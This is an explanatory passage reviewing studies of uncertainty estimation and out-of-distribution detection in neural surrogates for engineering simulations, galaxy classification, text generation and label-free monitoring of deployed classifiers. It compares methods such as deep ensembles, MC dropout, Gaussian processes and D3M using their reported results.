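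Two limits that softmax places on spread also don't apply to regression. Mutual information (MI) has to be small when the predictions are nearly flat, and the probabilities of ReLU classifiers can stop changing far from the data. The spread of numerical predictions has no upper limit. If two ReLU networks end in linear pieces with slopes of 1 and −1, the gap between their predictions grows by 2 for every unit of distance, but the gap stays constant if the slopes are equal.

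Spread still cannot measure an error that all the predictions share. For $M$ predictions $f_m$ with average $\bar f$ and a true value $y$,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m-y)^2 = (\bar f-y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m-\bar f)^2$$

The last term is the spread, which does not depend on the true value. Predictions of 9, 10 and 11 have a variance of 0.67 whether the true value is 10, which equals their average, or 20, which is 10 away from it.

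### Cars, airfoils and crashes

In computer-aided engineering (CAE), engineers use neural networks called surrogates to imitate slow physical simulations. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) tested whether such networks give a useful warning when a design is unfamiliar. They work at NVIDIA and used its implementations of three known methods.

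In the main experiment, the networks learned to predict air pressure and friction on the surface of cars from 3,252 simulated fastbacks. The OOD inputs were 100 notchbacks, whose rears are fairly similar to those of fastbacks, and 100 estate cars, whose rears are blunter. The deep ensemble had five members. MC dropout made 20 passes, using a version that learns each layer's dropout rate. The third method replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process (GP), which computes a variance in one pass from the distance between an input's features and learned reference points. This method also learns to predict the size of the remaining error and adds it to the variance.

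Each car's score was the predicted standard deviation averaged over its surface. The table gives the changes in pressure error and pressure spread relative to fastbacks, followed by the AUROC for separating the two body styles.

| Method | Notchback: error / spread | AUROC | Estate car: error / spread | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | +4.9% / −1.2% | 0.451 | +18.3% / +2.9% | 0.650 |
| Deep ensemble | +3.7% / +0.7% | 0.562 | +34.6% / +10.8% | 0.883 |
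| GP variance | +4.5% / −2.3% | 0.452 | +23.5% / +3.8% | 0.684 |
| GP variance plus learned error | +4.5% / +0.1% | 0.514 | +23.5% / +3.9% | 0.719 |

Spread rose for estate cars, the larger change in shape, but hardly moved for notchbacks, the smaller one. Failing to detect the notchbacks may not matter much, since the predictions for them were only slightly worse. On estate cars, errors grew much faster than the spread with every method. The ensemble still separated most estate cars from fastbacks, since an 11% rise in spread is enough if the average spread varies little from one fastback to another.

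The ensemble outperformed MC dropout partly because it had more of its own error to detect. Its average prediction was less accurate on estate cars, with a relative pressure error of 0.280 against 0.244 for the dropout network.

Within a single car, spread indicated fairly well where the errors were. The rank correlation between spread and error on fastbacks was 0.56 for MC dropout and 0.55 for the ensemble, and it was almost the same on estate cars. MC dropout matched the ensemble at locating errors but was much worse at recognising an unfamiliar car. Some of the correlation may arise because both errors and spread can be larger where the pressure is large or changes abruptly. Comparing spread with the size of the predicted pressure as an indicator of error would test this, much as a comparison with MSP tests whether spread adds anything in classification.

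The drag calculations suggest that the two methods also disagree in different ways. Drag is a sum over the whole surface. Tangsali and colleagues estimated its uncertainty once by treating the spread at each point as independent, and once by computing drag separately from each complete prediction. The second estimate was about 1.1 times the first for MC dropout but 15 to 22 times the first for the ensemble. For a sum of $n$ equally weighted points whose predictions have an average correlation of $\rho$, this factor is

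$$\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With 100,000 points, a correlation of 0.003 gives a factor of 17. The ensemble members' predictions must therefore differ over broad areas of the car. Differences between dropout passes are either more like independent noise at each point or cancel out over the surface. Neither method's estimate of drag uncertainty consistently tracked the actual drag errors.

The second experiment varied the angle at which air meets an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing. The networks trained on angles from about −2.5 to 12.5 degrees, and the 196 OOD cases were up to 2.5 degrees outside that range at either end. MC dropout reached an AUROC of 0.773, compared with 0.914 for the GP variance. The dropout network was also a poor surrogate, with more than twice the average error of an ordinary network on familiar angles. Adding the learned error to the GP variance made it better at predicting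 errors, raising its correlation with the actual error from 0.638 to 0.682, but worse at detecting unfamiliar angles, lowering its AUROC to 0.849. The experiment did not include an ensemble.

The spread again grew less than the error. Tangsali and colleagues rescaled the predicted standard deviations to match the typical errors on familiar angles. On unfamiliar angles, the errors were about twice as large as predicted for MC dropout and nearly five times as large for the GP. Rescaling cannot fix this because it multiplies the spread by the same factor on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

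More dropout passes slightly strengthened the correlation between spread and error, which on one airfoil rose from 0.570 with 5 passes to 0.645 with 20 and 0.658 with 40.

In the third experiment, spread was lower where error was higher. The networks predicted how a car's structure deforms in a crash, for designs that differed only in the thickness of 33 components. All seven held-out designs were within the range used for training, but in two of them the structure rebounded strongly. MC dropout's error on these two was 1.77 times its error on the other five, while its spread was 0.89 times as large. Seven designs are too few for a general conclusion, but they give an example of the shared error in the formula above, on inputs that no OOD detector would be expected to flag.

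### Flow under three increasing shifts

In *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autoencoder–RNN Surrogate*, Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026) studied a network that replaces the molecular part of a fluid simulation. An autoencoder compresses the velocity field into a short code and reconstructs the field from it, and a recurrent network predicts the code for the next time step. The training data came from the swirling flow behind a cylinder.

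They ordered three OOD sets by severity. The mildest came from distant parts of the same flow, where the swirls have weakened. The next was Couette flow, in which the speed of fluid between two parallel plates changes linearly from one plate to the other. The most severe consisted of random numbers. The table gives AUROC for the autoencoder alone.

| Method | Distant region | Couette flow | Random numbers |
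|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of six | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MC dropout | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.649 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.485 | 0.004 | 0.683 |
| Evidential network | 0.615 | 0.718 | 0.783 |
| Gaussian process on the code | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Neither the Gaussian process nor the evidential network, which outputs the parameters of a distribution in one pass, compares several predictions. Among the methods that do compare them, only the ensemble was reliable. MC dropout was weak throughout and did worse on Couette flow than on the milder shift, so its spread did not simply rise with the severity of the shift.

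The Laplace approximation almost always gave Couette flow a lower OOD score than the training flow, possibly because it varied at most 30 parameters of the last layer. The variance depends on the size of the features those parameters multiply, and a smooth, simple flow may produce small features. The straight-line prior in the earlier regression example had the same problem at $x=0$. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.996 on Couette flow, but finding that out requires OOD data, and the reversed score would detect random numbers worse than chance.

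The settings explain much of the contrast between methods. Ebert and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.001 to protect accuracy. At that rate, 77% of passes through a layer of 256 units would switch off no units, so the result is weak evidence about MC dropout at ordinary rates. They chose the Gaussian process settings partly by how well these separated the OOD data, so the method's near-perfect scores are optimistic. Each dataset had only five simulation runs. With one score per run, AUROC could change only in steps of 0.02, even allowing for ties, so a value such as 0.952 must come from several scores per run, which are not independent.

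Adding the recurrent network removed most of the ensemble's advantage. The ensemble's AUROC fell to 0.541 on the distant region, 0.574 on Couette flow and 0.720 on random numbers, while the Gaussian process stayed at 1.000. The recurrent networks had all trained on codes from the same autoencoder, but the ensemble paired them with different autoencoders. Ebert and colleagues attribute the drop to this mismatch, which would make the members disagree on familiar flow too.

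Couette flow also illustrates the difference between an unfamiliar input and an inaccurate prediction. The Gaussian process scored it as more unfamiliar than random numbers, but Ebert and colleagues point out that a network may predict such a simple flow well. In that case, a user who reruns the computationally intensive simulation for every flagged input would waste computation on it.

### Galaxies

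Scientific surveys also use classifiers, as in the satellite-image experiments of Anumasa and colleagues. Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) trained a ResNet-34 to sort telescope images of galaxies into nine classes by shape. Their OOD set had 15,006 images from four classes absent from training: mergers, disturbed mergers, irregular galaxies and galaxies with round bulges.

They combined MC dropout with IsoMaxPlus, a training loss that bases the probability of a class on the distance from an image's features $\varphi(x)$ to a learned centre $c_k$:

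$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{-E\lVert \varphi(x)-c_k\rVert}}{\sum_j e^{-E\lVert \varphi(x)-c_j\rVert}}$$

The constant $E$ is 10 in training and 1 at test time, which makes predictions at test time less certain. With two classes at distances of 1 and 2, the nearer class gets a probability of 0.99995 in training but only 0.73 at test time.

Prakash and colleagues report that IsoMaxPlus increased the share of OOD images caught at the 95% setting by nearly 90% relative to ordinary training. They do not give the shares, so the rise could be from 10% to about 19% or from 50% to about 95%. Their plots show OOD galaxies shifted towards higher entropy and greater distance from the class centres, with some overlap remaining.

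Dropout showed no clear benefit. Accuracy was 98.4% with or without it, and the calibration error was 0.0026 without dropout and 0.0033 with 50 dropout passes, compared with 0.0095 for ordinary training. Prakash and colleagues tested dropout only with IsoMaxPlus and reported no OOD result for the spread between passes. The study therefore supports distance-based training more than it supports using disagreement between passes.

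### Generated text

A language model that writes a summary or a translation produces a sequence of words, each with its own probability. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, compared several ways of detecting unfamiliar inputs to such models. One of them, log-perplexity, is the average surprise of the model's own output. For an input $x$ and an output of $L$ words or word pieces $y_1,\dots,y_L$, it is

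$$-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log p(y_l \mid y_1,\dots,y_{l-1},x)$$

Other scores use the entropy of the output or the distance between the input's features and those of the training data. Hofmann and colleagues' method, AP-OOD, changes how a distance score combines the features of individual words. Averaging these features can hide what is unusual about a text. If a familiar text has two words with features (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an unfamiliar one has (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both average to (0, 0). AP-OOD instead learns several directions in feature space and, for each, gives more weight to words whose features point in that direction.

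The summarisation model was trained on BBC articles, and its OOD inputs were other news, Reddit posts and chat conversations. The English-to-French translation model had eight OOD sets, including medical and legal texts. The table reports AUROC throughout, and its distance scores use input features.

| Score | Summaries: CNN and Daily Mail | Summaries: mean of four sets | Translation: mean of eight sets |
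|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.417 | 0.638 | 0.723 |
| Entropy | 0.598 | 0.793 | 0.691 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.710 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.543 | 0.804 | 0.710 |
| AP-OOD | 0.975 | 0.989 | 0.748 |

Perplexity and entropy were poor at detecting out-of-distribution inputs in summarization but competitive in translation. Hofmann and colleagues explain that a text has many good summaries, so the output is uncertain even for familiar articles, whereas a sentence has fewer good translations.

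A language model can generate several answers to the same prompt by choosing words at random according to their probabilities, but these answers all come from one predictive distribution, so differences between them can reflect ordinary entropy. In case A, for example, all four predictions were (0.5, 0.5), and two labels drawn at random would differ half the time even though the predictions are identical. Measuring disagreement between predictions would also require changing the network between answers, for instance with dropout.

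The spread of sampled answers could be high for a familiar input and low for an unfamiliar one. Several good summaries of a familiar article may differ, at least in wording. Hofmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a summariser trained on BBC news often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". If the model gives that sentence nearly all the probability, nearly every sample will repeat it.

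None of the scores that Hofmann and colleagues describe compares several sampled answers, so their results do not show how well disagreement among sampled answers detects unfamiliar inputs. They mention earlier work on OOD detection in translation, and they distinguish OOD detection from hallucination detection, which often aims to find prompts that a model is unlikely to answer truthfully. A method that detects hallucinations well might not detect unfamiliar inputs, because a model can give conflicting wrong answers to a familiar kind of question, and a model trained only on news can summarise a cooking recipe correctly every time.

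### Disagreement over a batch

A hospital that uses a classifier may want to know whether its accuracy has dropped since deployment, even if nobody can say which patients are affected. D3M, the method of Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, answers this by measuring disagreement over a batch of $m$ unlabelled inputs. It uses one network whose last layer outputs a Gaussian distribution over the logits for each input. The test has four steps:

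1. For each input $i$, average the predictions over many draws of the logits and record the top class, $\bar y_i$.
2. Draw new logits for every input, divide them by a temperature $\tau$, and pick a label $\hat y_i$ at random from the resulting probabilities. Repeat this $K$ times.
3. For each repetition, compute the share of inputs whose drawn label differs from the recorded one, and keep the largest share:

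$$\phi = \max_{k}\;\frac{1}{m}\,\#\{i : \hat y_i^{(k)} \ne \bar y_i\}$$

4. Raise an alarm if $\phi$ reaches a threshold.

Nguyen and colleagues set the threshold by computing $\phi$ for many batches drawn from held-out ID data and taking the value that only a share $\alpha$ of them exceed. A new ID batch should then trigger an alarm with probability of about $\alpha$, provided that the held-out data are representative and $m$, $K$ and $\tau$ stay the same. This false-alarm rate applies to each batch separately, so with $\alpha = 0.05$ and one batch a day, a hospital should expect about 18 false alarms a year.

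A batch can reveal a shift that no single input reveals because random variation averages out. Suppose a drawn label differs from the recorded one for 10% of familiar inputs and 20% of shifted ones. For a single input, this difference gives an AUROC of only 0.55. In a batch of 100, we expect 10 differing labels before the shift and 20 after it. A threshold of 16 gives a false alarm 4% of the time and detects the shift 87% of the time. With the false alarm rate still below 5%, the detection rate would be 56% for batches of 50 and 12% for batches of 10. (The calculation uses one repetition; taking the maximum over $K$ changes the numbers but not the principle.)

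D3M draws labels at random, so its statistic does not necessarily measure spread. With $\tau = 1$, the chance that a drawn label differs from the recorded one equals one minus the MSP of the averaged prediction. The statistic then depends on the average confidence in the batch, and identical flat predictions raise it as much as conflicting ones. When $\tau$ is close to 0, each draw nearly always gives its own top class, so only conflicts between draws raise the statistic. Nguyen and colleagues leave $\tau$ as a setting to tune.

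D3M and Detectron are methods for monitoring deployed classifiers. D3M was tested on medical records of heart disease, on CIFAR-10.1 and on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images. The table gives the share of shifts detected with batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs.

| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distance (relative Mahalanobis) | 0.11 / 0.36 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.16 / 0.40 / 0.89 |
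| Deep ensemble | 0.13 / 0.32 / 0.64 | 0.33 / 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.14 / 0.26 / 0.82 |
| Detectron | 0.24 / 0.57 / 0.82 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.83 | 0.97 / 1.00 / 0.96 |
| D3M | 0.38 / 0.25 / 0.69 | 0.40 / 0.45 / 0.74 | 0.89 / 0.93 / 0.99 |

Larger batches generally helped. D3M came close to the deep ensemble or beat it while using only one network, but Detectron was better in most columns. The D3M values average only the runs whose false alarm rate on ID data stayed below $\alpha$. This may make D3M look better than it is, and it implies that the false alarm rate can exceed $\alpha$ in practice. On heart disease, the standard deviations for D3M were between 0.19 and 0.33, so the drop from 0.38 to 0.25 is probably noise.

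Nguyen and colleagues designed D3M to raise an alarm only when a model's accuracy falls. In hospital records used to predict death within 14 days, the patient data changed over the years but accuracy hardly did. Measures of distance between the old and new data raised many alarms, while D3M did not. They also trained a classifier on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually mixed patients over 85 into the new data. Accuracy fell, and D3M detected the change more often as the share of older patients grew.

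Their theory covers covariate shift. New classes could go undetected if the network labels them confidently. If it labels every dog a truck, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, a batch of dogs may have no more disagreement than a batch of trucks. A batch alarm also does not identify the inputs that caused it. One unusual patient in a batch of 50 can change $\phi$ by at most 0.02, so a doctor still needs a separate score for that patient.
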